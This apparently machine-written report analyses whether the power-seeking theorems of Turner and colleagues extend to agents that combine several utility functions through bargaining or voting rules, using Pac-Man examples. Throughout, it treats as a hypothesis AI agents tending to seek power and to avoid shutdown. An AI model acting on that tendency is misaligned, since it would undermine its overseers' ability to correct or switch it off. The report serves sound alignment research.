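# Do power-seeking theorems cover bargaining agents and agents with several utility functions?

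## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The power-seeking theorems are a small family of mathematical results about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same things along the way, such as staying switched on, holding resources and keeping their options open. One of the broadest results, from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), applies to decision procedures that can be redirected by shuffling which outcomes get which values. Most settings of the goal then lead the agent to the larger of two sets of outcomes, which Turner and Tadepalli interpret as a tendency to seek power. Their main theorem about expected utility gives the agent a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It is much less clear whether the proof still works for an agent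 with several utility functions. Such an agent might bargain among its goals by multiplying the gains each would make, take a geometric average over several guesses about the right goal, act only when all of its parts consent, or have preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked.

Some agents are naturally described as several parties with different goals. A committee or a firm is made up of such parties. A single decision-maker may be unsure which goal is right and want a policy that does tolerably well by each candidate. Even a person with settled values usually has more than one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this last point against the usual arguments for instrumental convergence. He observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare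 of others, fairness and the rule of law. He does not formalize the point. To calculate what such an agent will do, a theorist has to specify how the goals combine. One way is to treat each goal as a party with its own interests and write down a rule for settling their disputes.

### Pac-Man and three outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli introduce their result with a simplified version of the arcade game Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at a cherry or an apple. Set A contains only the ghost ending, and set B contains the cherry and apple endings. A utility function replaces the game's usual score. It gives each ending a number, and Pac-Man heads for the ending with the highest number.

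Suppose the numbers are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways of handing them out:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Where Pac-Man ends | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | B |

Four assignments take Pac-Man to B and two take him to A, because each ending gets the 10 equally often, and B has two endings while A has one. The count does not depend on fruit or ghosts.

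A slightly different argument generalizes. Death is best under the assignment in the top row. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's changes the row to 5, 10, 0, which makes the cherry best. Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's instead gives 0, 5, 10, which makes the apple best. The same two swaps turn the second row into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. These four new assignments are all different and all favour B, so every goal that makes death best has two variants that make survival best.

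This is called power-seeking because Pac-Man can reach either fruit only by staying alive, and staying alive gives him choices he would lose by dying. Power-seeking is an interpretation of the mathematics, which deals only with sets of outcomes and the ways of relabelling them.

### Retargetability

We need a few definitions to state the Pac-Man count as a theorem. Let θ be the parameter of the agent's decision procedure, which for Pac-Man is the utility function. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up in the set of outcomes A when the parameter is θ. The orbit of θ is the set of all versions of θ produced by permuting the outcomes, so the six rows of the table make up one orbit. Some orbits are smaller, such as that of the utilities 10, 10 and 0, which has three members because swapping the two tens changes nothing. If only some parameters are allowed, only the allowed members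 of an orbit count.

"Most" also has an exact meaning. For a number n of at least 1, "B beats A for most of the orbit, by a factor n" means that in every orbit, the parameters with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) are at least n times as numerous as those with p(B | θ) < p(A | θ). Pac-Man's four against two gives a factor of 2. The statement is weaker than it sounds because ties count for neither side, so an orbit made up entirely of ties satisfies it for any n. It does imply that B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n+1) of the parameters in each orbit, which is two thirds when n = 2 and 99.9 per cent when n = 999.

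Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure simply retargetable from A to B when a single permutation φ reverses every choice of A over B, so that whenever the parameter θ makes A more likely than B, the permuted parameter φ·θ makes B more likely than A. This is enough for a factor of 1, meaning that B is the more likely set for at least as many members of each orbit as A is. A procedure can be simply retargetable from A to B but not from B to A. For example, swapping ghost and cherry reverses every choice of death but not every choice of life, since the assignment 5, 0, 10 becomes 0, 5, 10 and the apple is still best. No permutation can reverse all four assignments favouring life, because each would have to become a different assignment favouring death, and there are only two of those.

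A larger factor takes more permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B when, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations that satisfy three conditions on all the members of the orbit that favour A:

1. Each of the n permutations flips the choice, so that the permuted parameter favours B.
2. Each permuted parameter is allowed.
3. The permuted parameters are distinct. Two different permutations never lead to the same result, even when they start from two different parameters favouring A.

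Theorem 3.6 then states that an n-fold retargetable procedure favours B over A for most of every orbit, by a factor of n. The proof counts the members of an orbit, with those that favour A in one pile and those that favour B in another. Applying the permutation φ₁ to everything in the A pile flips the choice, and the results are allowed, so they all lie in the B pile. There are as many results as parameters in the A pile, because a permutation never merges two different parameters into one. Each of the other permutations, φ₂ to φₙ, yields another batch of the same size in the B pile, and no two batches overlap because the permuted parameters are distinct. The B pile is therefore at least n times as large as the A pile. For Pac-Man, the A pile has two members, the two swaps yield two batches of two, and the B pile has four.

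The theorem fails without the distinctness condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule for three outcomes whose parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The rule favours A for the orderings 132, 213 and 321, and favours B for the other three. Swapping the first number with either the second or the third turns every ordering that favours A into one that favours B. But the six results fall on only three orderings, each reached twice, so the orbit splits evenly instead of favouring B by a factor of 2.

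The condition that permuted parameters also be allowed matters more in practice. Suppose, in a variation that is not in the paper, that Pac-Man's designers never give the cherry the highest number. Four assignments remain, two with the ghost on top and two with the apple on top. Swapping the ghost and cherry now leads outside the allowed set, so only the swap of ghost and apple is left, and the factor drops from 2 to 1. If the designers also never put the apple on top, every allowed goal would lead to death. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about agents whose goals come from a restricted list, unless enough of the relevant swaps stay within the list.

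Under these definitions, θ does not have to be a utility function. Another of the paper's toy rules takes a whole number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise sends him to the fruit. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations, each of which turns the one setting that favours death into a different setting that favours survival. The parameter can also be a list of utility functions, so it is reasonable to ask about agents with several goals.

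### Copies, and rules that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli give a shortcut for a large class of rules that avoids the tedious work of checking the three conditions by hand. They also drop the assumption that the agent can bring about any outcome for certain, and instead have it choose from a menu C of outcome lotteries. An outcome lottery is a probability distribution over a finite list of d outcomes, written as a vector of d numbers. In the Pac-Man example, with the outcomes in the order ghost, cherry, apple, certain death is (1, 0, 0) and a coin toss between the fruits is (0, ½, ½). The utility function u is a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the lottery's expected utility.

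B must be larger than A in a fairly strict sense. B contains n copies of A when there are n swaps of outcomes that each carry A onto a part of B, its copy of A, and leave the other copies unchanged. A swap may exchange several pairs of outcomes at once, and doing it twice restores the original order. For example, swapping ghost and cherry carries {ghost} onto {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, while swapping ghost and apple carries {ghost} onto {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged. So {cherry, apple} contains two copies of {ghost}.

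Having more lotteries is not enough to make a set preferred under most permutations of the utilities, as an example that is not from the paper shows. A again holds only certain death by the ghost. B holds two gambles, one with a 30 per cent chance of the cherry and a 70 per cent chance of the apple, the other with those chances reversed. B has twice as many members as A but contains no copy of it, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn a certainty into a gamble. The utilities 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. If the ghost has 10, Pac-Man picks death. If the ghost has 9, he still picks death, because the better gamble is worth only 7. He prefers B only if the ghost has 0. Four of the six permutations therefore favour A, the smaller set.

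Theorem A.13 covers every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the number of lotteries and their expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli call such rules EU-determined. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies also map the whole menu C onto itself. Then any EU-determined rule for selecting from C favours B over A for most of every orbit, by a factor of n.

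Relabeling outcomes the same way in a lottery and in the utility function leaves expected utility unchanged, because each probability still multiplies the same value. An EU-determined rule depends only on expected utilities, so its choice probabilities don't change either. Suppose some u makes A likelier than B, and apply the first swap φ₁ to everything. The set A becomes its copy B₁, u becomes φ₁·u, and the menu stays the same. Under φ₁·u, the agent therefore picks from B₁ with the same probability it gave A under u, and since B includes B₁, B is at least that likely. A now has the probability that B₁ had under u, which was at most B's probability under u and therefore lower than A's. So B is likelier than A under φ₁·u.

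Distinctness follows from the requirement that each swap leave the other copies as they were. Imagine that u′ and u″ both favour A and that φ₁·u′ and φ₂·u″ are the same parameter. Under this shared parameter the second copy, B₂, has the probability that A had under u″, because φ₂ carried A onto it. It also has the probability that B₂ itself had under u′, because φ₁ left it alone, and that is less than A had under u′. So A is less likely under u″ than under u′. Exchange the roles of the two parameters and the same reasoning shows that A is less likely under u′ than under u″, which is a contradiction. (The paper reaches the theorem by way of a more permissive lemma, Lemma B.9, for which it is enough that relabelling never lowers the probabilities.)

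Many familiar models of choice are EU-determined. The table applies six of them, and one rule that the theorem does not cover, to Pac-Man's utilities of 10, 5 and 0. For each, it counts the permutations that make each set more likely to be chosen. The counts for the first four are Turner and Tadepalli's. Those for best-of-two and the quantilizer are calculated here from the definitions of those rules.

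| Rule | How it picks from the menu | B likelier | Tie | A likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | The highest expected utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizing | The lowest expected utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | At random, with probability proportional to the exponential of expected utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | At random among lotteries worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
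| Best-of-two | Draws two lotteries at random and keeps the better | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform quantilizing, top half | At random from the top half of the menu | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stubborn | Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The minimizer is perhaps the most instructive of these, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on competence or rationality. It always picks the outcome it values least, yet it still ends up with the fruit in four cases out of six, because the 0 also lands on B twice as often as on A.

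The result for the satisficer is weaker. In the caption to their worked figures, Turner and Tadepalli say B has a strict lead in two thirds of the permutations for each of the four rules they tabulate, but their own numbers for the satisficer show a strict lead in one third and ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that B lead at least twice as often as the alternative, and B leads in two permutations while the alternative leads in none. But an agent that is indifferent between life and death under most of its possible goals seeks power only weakly.

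A quantilizer samples from the best fraction of some base distribution over options, and the paper's result assumes that this distribution is uniform. If the distribution gave extra weight to A, the quantilizer's choice would depend on which option is A as well as on the options' expected utilities. For the other five EU-determined rules in the table, the result also holds when the agent's utility function is drawn from a probability distribution. In that case, one permutes the whole distribution.

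The stubborn rule always picks A, whatever the parameter. No permutation changes its choice, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply. This is because the rule has a built-in bias towards the smaller set, which no setting of the parameter can remove. Ignoring the parameter is not enough to exempt a rule. A rule that picks one of the three endings uniformly at random also ignores it, but Turner and Tadepalli count that rule as trivially retargetable, since it gives B a probability of two thirds under every parameter and there are no choices of A to reverse. Any rule that treats one particular outcome as special is worth checking for a bias like the stubborn rule's.

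### From the 2021 theorem to the 2022 one

The 2022 theorem grew out of an earlier one about optimal behaviour, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. These processes are the standard mathematical model of an agent learning from reward. Each has a finite set of states, a set of actions that move the agent from state to state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function that scores each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as the environment permits. Both theorems belong to a wider family, in which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also includes work by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) and by Krakovna and Kramar (2023).

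Turner and colleagues looked for symmetries in the environment. Roughly, if the futures open to the agent after one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations of any reward function as the second. Their strongest results concern agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the long-run pattern of visits to states matters. Such agents tend to end up in the larger set of long-run patterns, and tend not to settle in a given state if they could settle in others. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. In the full game of Pac-Man, the immediate "game over" screen is one such state, and a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. The same paper defines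 power as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, but the 2022 theorem does not need that measure.

The argument changed in three ways in 2022. First, it no longer assumes optimality, so the objection that no real agent is optimal no longer applies. Second, it no longer needs a Markov decision process and applies to any function that assigns numbers to A and B and takes a parameter that one can permute. Third, "most" now includes a factor. In 2021 it meant only that B does at least as well as A in each orbit, which is compatible with an even split. Turner and colleagues asked then whether an environment with a million suitable permutations guarantees a stronger incentive than an environment with one. Theorem 3.6 shows that it does, provided the permutations meet the distinctness condition. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,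 which collects both papers, concludes that the more power is available, the larger the share of parameter settings under which the agent seeks it. The theorem does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli do not see how to apply it to some environments, such as partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states.

### A share of settings, without a probability

The factor of 999 compares counts of orbit members, each given the same weight, so it is not the odds that an agent will go for the larger set. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be likelier than others in practice. Turning the count into a probability requires the further premise that the process producing the agent's goal is equally likely to produce any permutation of it. That premise would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about where the goal came from,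 but it describes designers poorly, because they usually try to specify a good goal. Turner and colleagues concede this too, and reply that it may still be hard to find orbit members that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but that is a claim about how hard goals are to specify, which the theorem does not establish. Thorstad goes further, arguing that facts about permutations of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave.

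The comparisons also cannot simply be combined into a ranking. Suppose that most of an orbit favours going right over going left, and that most of it favours going left over shutdown. It does not follow that most of the orbit ranks the three in that order, because the two majorities may have different members. Turner and colleagues give the same warning about their own rankings of power.

Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on what the parameter assigns values to. In the Pac-Man example, it scores final outcomes, and staying alive makes more of them reachable. But a parameter can also score immediate moves. Turner and Tadepalli describe a video game character with five moves available at the start, four of them fatal. A rule that scores end states will tend to pick the safe move, because it is the only way to reach anything worthwhile. A rule that scores the moves themselves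 is also retargetable, but from the safe move to the four fatal ones, so it will tend to get the character killed.

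## When does the proof cover a rule that uses several utility functions?

Theorem A.13 takes a single utility function as its parameter. An agent with several goals instead has a profile, a list of k utility functions, one for each member (or party) within the agent. The theorem still covers an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, because that agent makes the same choices as one whose only utility function is the weighted sum.

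Most ways of combining goals do not reduce to a single utility function. Suppose Pac-Man has two members. One values the ghost, cherry and apple endings at 10, 0 and 4, and the other at 0, 10 and 4. A fourth option is a random device that sends him to each ending with probability one third, which is worth 14/3, or about 4.7, to each member. Under the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-off member does best, Pac-Man takes the device, because the ghost and the cherry each leave one member with nothing and the apple gives both only 4. No expected utility maximizer would strictly prefer the device to all three endings, since its value is the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So the theorem cannot be applied to maximin by substituting a single utility function.

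However, Turner and Tadepalli derive Theorem A.13 from Lemma B.9, whose parameter can be anything that permutations of the outcomes act on, including a profile of utility functions. The extension to profiles below is derived here from their lemmas and is not a published theorem. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a blog post by paulom, contains a related result, but it also covers only one utility function at a time.

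### Shuffling cards

It helps to write a profile as a table with a row for each member and a column for each outcome. Here is one for Pac-Man:

| | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each column shows what one outcome is worth to each member. The ghost's column is (20, 1), the cherry's is (8, 3) and the apple's is (4, 5). A joint permutation relabels the outcomes in the same way on the menu and in every member's utility function. When the menu as a whole stays the same, this reassigns the columns among the outcomes without changing the numbers in them.

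Lemma B.9 has four conditions:

1. The set of allowed parameters is closed under permutation, so that relabelling the outcomes never turns an allowed parameter into a forbidden one.
2. Choice probabilities do not fall under joint permutation. If one relabels both a set of lotteries and the parameter, the agent is at least as likely to choose from the relabelled set as it was to choose from the original.
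3. The probability of choosing from a set does not fall when the set grows.
4. B contains n copies of A.

The first condition holds if every profile is allowed. It also holds for many smaller families, such as all profiles whose two members want exactly opposite things, or all profiles whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Shuffling the cards preserves any restriction on how the members' goals relate, as long as it doesn't refer to a particular outcome.

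To check the second condition, we use the fact that relabelling the outcomes in both a lottery and a utility function leaves the expected utility unchanged. This is true for every member, so a lottery x keeps its list of expected utilities, (x·u₁, …, x·u_k), where u₁ to u_k are the members' utility functions. For example, a coin toss between cherry and apple has the list (6, 4) in the table above. If we swap ghost and cherry everywhere, the lottery becomes a coin toss between ghost and apple. The ghost now has the card (8, 3), so the list is still (6, 4).

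Now suppose the agent's rule makes the probability of choosing from a set X depend only on the lists for the lotteries in X and the lists for the lotteries on the menu C. Relabelling X, C and the profile together then leaves that probability unchanged. The second condition, however, relabels only X and the profile and keeps the menu fixed. Lemma B.10 handles this difference when the swaps that produce the copies map C onto itself, because relabelling then leaves the menu unchanged.

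The third condition is true of any probability, and the fourth is only about lotteries, so it doesn't depend on the number of members. Lemma B.9 therefore gives the extension. If B contains n copies of A, if the swaps leave the menu unchanged, and if the rule depends only on lists of expected utilities, then in every joint orbit at least n times as many profiles make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B, where n doesn't depend on the number of members.

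The proof for one utility function also works, almost word for word, for a rule that uses several. The proof compares only choice probabilities, so the number of utility functions used to produce them does not matter.

### Neutral rules

In social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, this kind of invariance is called neutrality. A voting rule is neutral if relabelling the candidates relabels the result in the same way and has no other effect. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, made neutrality one of the conditions that single out majority rule when there are two alternatives. In that case, neutrality means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, list neutrality among five standard axioms that majority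 rule satisfies. Another is anonymity, which means that the rule treats all voters alike.

The extension requires neutrality, which means the agent must treat outcomes alike. It doesn't require anonymity, so the result still holds if the agent weights one member's goals a hundred times as heavily as another's, or always obeys the same member.

For A and its copies, Lemma B.9 requires the probabilities to be exactly invariant under the swaps, even though its condition looks more permissive than neutrality. The condition is only that the probabilities must not fall under joint permutation, but each swap is its own inverse. If a probability rose under a swap, applying the swap again would lower it, which would violate the condition.

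Neutrality also covers rules that use more than lists of expected utilities. A neutral rule can depend on the worst outcome a lottery might bring each member, or rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 across all d outcomes. It can also favour certainties over gambles, because relabelling outcomes never turns a certainty into a gamble. The same argument covers all of these rules. Some social choice theorists use "neutrality" for a stronger condition, under which the ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. The extension does not need that condition, which would rule out the Borda count, a common voting method.

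A rule usually stops being neutral when it refers to an outcome by name. This happens if the members' payoffs from failing to agree are set to their utilities for a particular outcome, or if a status quo stands until the members approve a change. A different problem arises if one member's utilities are the same in every allowed profile, because the set of allowed profiles is then no longer closed under permutation.

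### Six rules on one menu

Many familiar ways of combining goals are neutral. The table below applies six of them to the three cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5) when the only options are the three certain endings. The last three columns give counts out of the six ways of dealing the cards to the outcomes, and B is again the set of the two fruit endings. All the entries were calculated for this report.

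| Rule | How it picks from a finite menu | Card chosen | B likelier | Tie | A likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Largest total of expected utilities | (20, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximin | Largest expected utility for the worst-off member | (4, 5) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nash product | Largest product of the members' gains over fixed disagreement numbers, here 0 and 0 | (8, 3) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
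| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Measures each member's gain as a share of the most that member could gain, and makes the smallest share as large as possible | (8, 3) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda count | Each member gives a lottery one point for every lottery it ranks lower, and the most points win | Three-way tie | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictator | Draws a member at random and gives it its favourite | (20, 1) or (4, 5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

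The sum, maximin and the Nash product pick three different cards, but the counts in their rows are the same because each card lands on the ghost in two deals and on a fruit in four. A committee of fifty, with fifty numbers on each card, would get the same counts as long as its rule picked a single card.

The usual definitions of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules assume that the parties can also agree on mixtures of options, so applying these rules to a finite menu takes some care. If every lottery leaves some member worse off than its disagreement number, the rule needs a fallback. The fallback must also be neutral, so it could choose at random from the whole menu but could not choose a designated default.

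Tie-breaking matters in the same way. The two members rank the three cards in opposite orders, so each card gets two Borda points and all three outcomes tie in every deal. If the agent breaks ties at random, it picks a fruit with probability two thirds in all six deals. If it instead picks the first tied outcome in its list, and the ghost is listed first, Pac-Man dies in all six.

### Shuffling each member's goals separately

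So far, each permutation has rearranged all members' utilities together. But a composite agent's goals could come from separate sources, in which case it would arguably be more natural to permute each member's utilities independently. With three outcomes and two members, each assigning three different values, a joint orbit has 6 profiles and an independent orbit has 36.

The verdict is the same when the two members' numbers are permuted independently. This amounts to choosing which of one member's numbers share a card with which of the other's, then dealing the cards. There are six ways to pair 20, 8 and 4 with 1, 3 and 5, and each pairing gives a separate joint orbit of six profiles, which accounts for all 36. The extension applies to each orbit, so B leads at least twice as often as A within each one and therefore across all 36 profiles. For the Nash product, every pairing has a single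 winning card, so B leads in 24 profiles and A in 12. For the random dictator, B leads in 16 profiles, A leads in 4 and the other 16 are ties.

The same argument works for any number of members and outcomes. A joint permutation is a special case of an independent one, so every independent orbit splits into whole joint orbits.

The joint version is more informative because it holds for each pattern of agreement and conflict separately. If two members want opposite things, they still do after any joint permutation, whereas permuting their utilities separately can make them agree. So a critic can't avoid the result just by saying that the members of a real agent are rivals, or that they mostly agree. The critic would have to say which outcomes they agree or disagree about, and argue that this rules out some assignments of utilities to outcomes or makes them less likely.

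### Ties and compromises

The random dictator satisfies the inequality as weakly as the satisficer did. In four deals out of six, the ghost has one member's favourite card and a fruit has the other's, so Pac-Man is as likely to die as to live. Such ties can be common when an agent divides its choice between opposed members, but they never occur for a strict maximizer with one utility function and three different utilities.

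A compromise can remove the tendency altogether. In the earlier example with the random device and the cards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the device gives every ending the same probability. Relabelling the outcomes therefore does not change it, and it is worth about 4.7 to each member in all six deals. The maximin rule selects the device every time. So does the Nash product with disagreement numbers of 0, since the device scores about 22 (4.7 squared) and no ending scores more than 16. The agent then never chooses directly from A or from B. All the conditions of the extension hold, but its conclusion that one count is at least twice the other is true only because both counts are zero.

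An expected utility maximizer takes the device only if it is indifferent among all three endings. Agents with conflicting goals can strictly prefer the device, so a whole orbit of ties is a more serious possibility for them. How often this happens depends on the goals and the menu. With the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5), the device would be worth only 3 to the second member, so the maximin rule would instead pick (4, 5), which gives each member at least 4.

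### Majorities that go round in a circle

The "most" relation is also not transitive, for one goal or for several. paulom gave an example in the online discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's paper, using a three-by-three table of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the entries by six turns its rows into lotteries:

| | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Gamble 2 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
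| Gamble 3 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose there are only three allowed goals, each valuing one ending at 1 and the others at 0. These goals make up a single orbit, and a gamble's expected utility is the probability it gives to the valued ending. A Boltzmann agent, which is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility, favours gamble 1 over gamble 2 if it values the cherry or the apple. It favours gamble 2 over gamble 3 if it values the ghost or the apple, and gamble 3 over gamble 1 if it values the ghost or the cherry. In each comparison, twice as many goals favour the first gamble named as favour the second, so the comparisons form a cycle.

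This is a Condorcet cycle, the standard example of how majority voting can go wrong. If each goal is a voter and each gamble is a candidate, the three voters rank the candidates 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3. Two of the three voters prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* uses the same kind of cycle to show that majority rule can violate transitivity. Counting which option most parameter settings in an orbit favor is also a majority vote, so it has the same problem.

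Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity, in Lemma B.1. Suppose a rule is more likely to choose from B than from A for most parameters in every orbit. The result still holds if one replaces B with a set that is at least as likely under every parameter, or A with a set that is never likelier. In general, one cannot chain two separate majority results, so comparing the sets at either end of the chain requires a separate count of copies. Chaining does work for rules that choose a single option with certainty, provided the sets do not overlap, because each comparison then depends only on how many parameters lead the rule to choose from each set.

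### Comparing averages instead

Averaging an option's probability over the orbit, instead of counting the settings in which it wins, avoids cycles. Averages are ordinary numbers, so they can always be ranked consistently. *Natural Abstraction* takes this approach for one utility function. Its score for a set of attainable outcomes can be any that respects relabelling and never falls when the set grows. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, the first set's total score over the orbit is at least as high as the second's.

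This report extends the argument to profiles and to n copies. Suppose the rule is neutral, the swaps leave the menu unchanged, and the n copies of A inside B do not overlap. Each copy then has the same average probability as A over a joint orbit, because the swap that carries A onto the copy pairs every profile with one in which the copy has the probability that A had. B includes all n copies, so its average probability is at least n times A's.

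paulom warns that a multiple of this sort is not guaranteed in the blog post's own setting, which asks whether an option is optimal. An agent that values all outcomes equally makes every option optimal, so the larger set gets no advantage. Choice probabilities avoid this difficulty because tied options have to share a total of 1.

For Pac-Man's three endings, any neutral rule that always chooses one of the endings gives death an average probability of exactly one third over the six deals. This is true of every rule in the table of six, including the random dictator, although its four ties made this hard to see. But the averages don't distinguish A from B when the agent chooses a compromise every time. If it takes the random device in all six deals, the average probability of choosing directly from the set is zero for both A and B.

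## Do agents that maximize a Nash product tend to seek power?

The table of six rules applied the Nash product to three certain endings, with both disagreement numbers set to 0. In the bargaining theory it comes from, the parties can also agree on lotteries, and what they get without an agreement often depends on a particular outcome. Both features affect whether the extension to profiles applies, but the second matters more. If Pac-Man goes to the ghost whenever his members fail to agree, he may die under most or all permutations of their goals.

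### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two parties who can cooperate in more than one way, such as an employer and a union. He plots every available lottery as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the two parties. These points form a convex set, because the parties can reach any point on the line segment between two of them by randomizing between the two. One of the points, the disagreement point, represents what each party gets if they don't cooperate.

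Nash then asks which point two rational bargainers would settle on. He imposes four conditions, the last of them through his choice of utility functions:

- Pareto optimality. They don't settle on a point if another one is better for both.
- Symmetry. If exchanging the two parties' roles leaves the set unchanged, they get equal utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If they would pick a point from a large set, they also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it.
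- Scale invariance. A person's preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility function, so changing either makes no difference to the bargain.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximize the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no other swap has a higher product.

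For k members with disagreement utilities d₁ to d_k, the general rule is to choose the lottery x that maximizes

(x·u₁ − d₁)^α₁ × … × (x·u_k − d_k)^α_k

among the lotteries that leave no member below its disagreement utility. Without that restriction, two losses could multiply to a positive number and pass for a good deal. The weights α₁ to α_k are positive and add up to 1. Symmetry makes them equal, and Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterized the two-person rules that remain without it. He showed that unequal weights are equivalent to replicating the parties, so weights of ⅔ and ⅓ describe an equal bargain among three parties, two of whom have the same goals.

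Nash's proof begins by rescaling both utility functions so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No point in the set can then have coordinates that add up to more than 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of one side. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the square. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is also the solution for the original set.

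Independence is the controversial condition, since the discarded options may have been the source of one party's bargaining power. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, requires it only for problems where all parties have the same maximum attainable utility. This gives a family of rules with Nash's at one extreme and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at the other. Every rule in the family depends only on the set of attainable utilities and the disagreement point, so the dispute over independence makes no difference to the power-seeking theorems.

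### Units

Rescaling a member's utility doesn't change which option the agent picks. Suppose three options are worth (6, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 6) to two members, and disagreement is worth (0, 0). With equal weights, the products of the gains are 6, 9 and 6, so the agent picks (3, 3). (Weights of ½ require taking the square root of each product, but that doesn't change their order.) Multiplying the first member's utilities by 10 changes the products to 60, 90 and 60, so the agent still picks (3, 3). The same holds for unequal weights, because the rescaling multiplies every weighted product by the same factor, 10^α₁. Rescaling can change which option has the highest sum, however. Here the sums go from 7, 6 and 7 to 61, 33 and 16, so the first member's favorite option goes from tying with the second member's favorite to having by far the highest sum.

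Adding a constant to a member's utilities also leaves the agent's choice unchanged, but only if one adds the same constant to the member's disagreement number. If the first member's utilities all rise by 10 while its disagreement number stays at 0, the products become 16, 39 and 66, and the agent switches to the option that was originally worth (1, 6). A disagreement number is therefore a substantive claim about what the member would get without an agreement, in the same units as the member's utilities.

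The extension to profiles doesn't rely on scale invariance, because joint permutations reassign utilities to outcomes without rescaling them. The extension also covers weighted sums, which are not scale invariant.

### What happens if the members disagree

Nash treats lotteries as equivalent if they have the same utilities for both parties. This is close to the neutrality that the extension requires, because relabelling the outcomes everywhere leaves his graph unchanged. But he makes one exception. In a bargaining situation, he writes, "one anticipation is especially distinguished", and that is the anticipation of no cooperation. (An anticipation is roughly an expected future, which may be a lottery.) Whether the extension applies depends on what the swaps do to this anticipation. The cases below and all the counts in the rest of this section are this report's own derivations, not published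 results.

In the simplest case, the disagreement point is a list of fixed numbers, which might represent what each member could get from some outside source however the game ends. A joint permutation doesn't change these numbers or any lottery's list of expected utilities, so it doesn't change the lottery's list of gains either. The extension therefore applies in full. It also applies if the rule calculates the numbers from the profile without singling out an outcome, for example by setting each member's number to the lowest utility that member assigns to any outcome.

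More often, failed bargaining leads to a particular outcome. Suppose Pac-Man's screen freezes until his members agree, and count the frozen screen as a fourth outcome that belongs to neither A nor B. Swapping ghost with cherry or ghost with apple doesn't move the frozen screen, so the disagreement utilities don't change. Turner and Tadepalli's Lemma B.9 requires the choice probabilities to be invariant only under the swaps that produce the copies, so the extension still applies.

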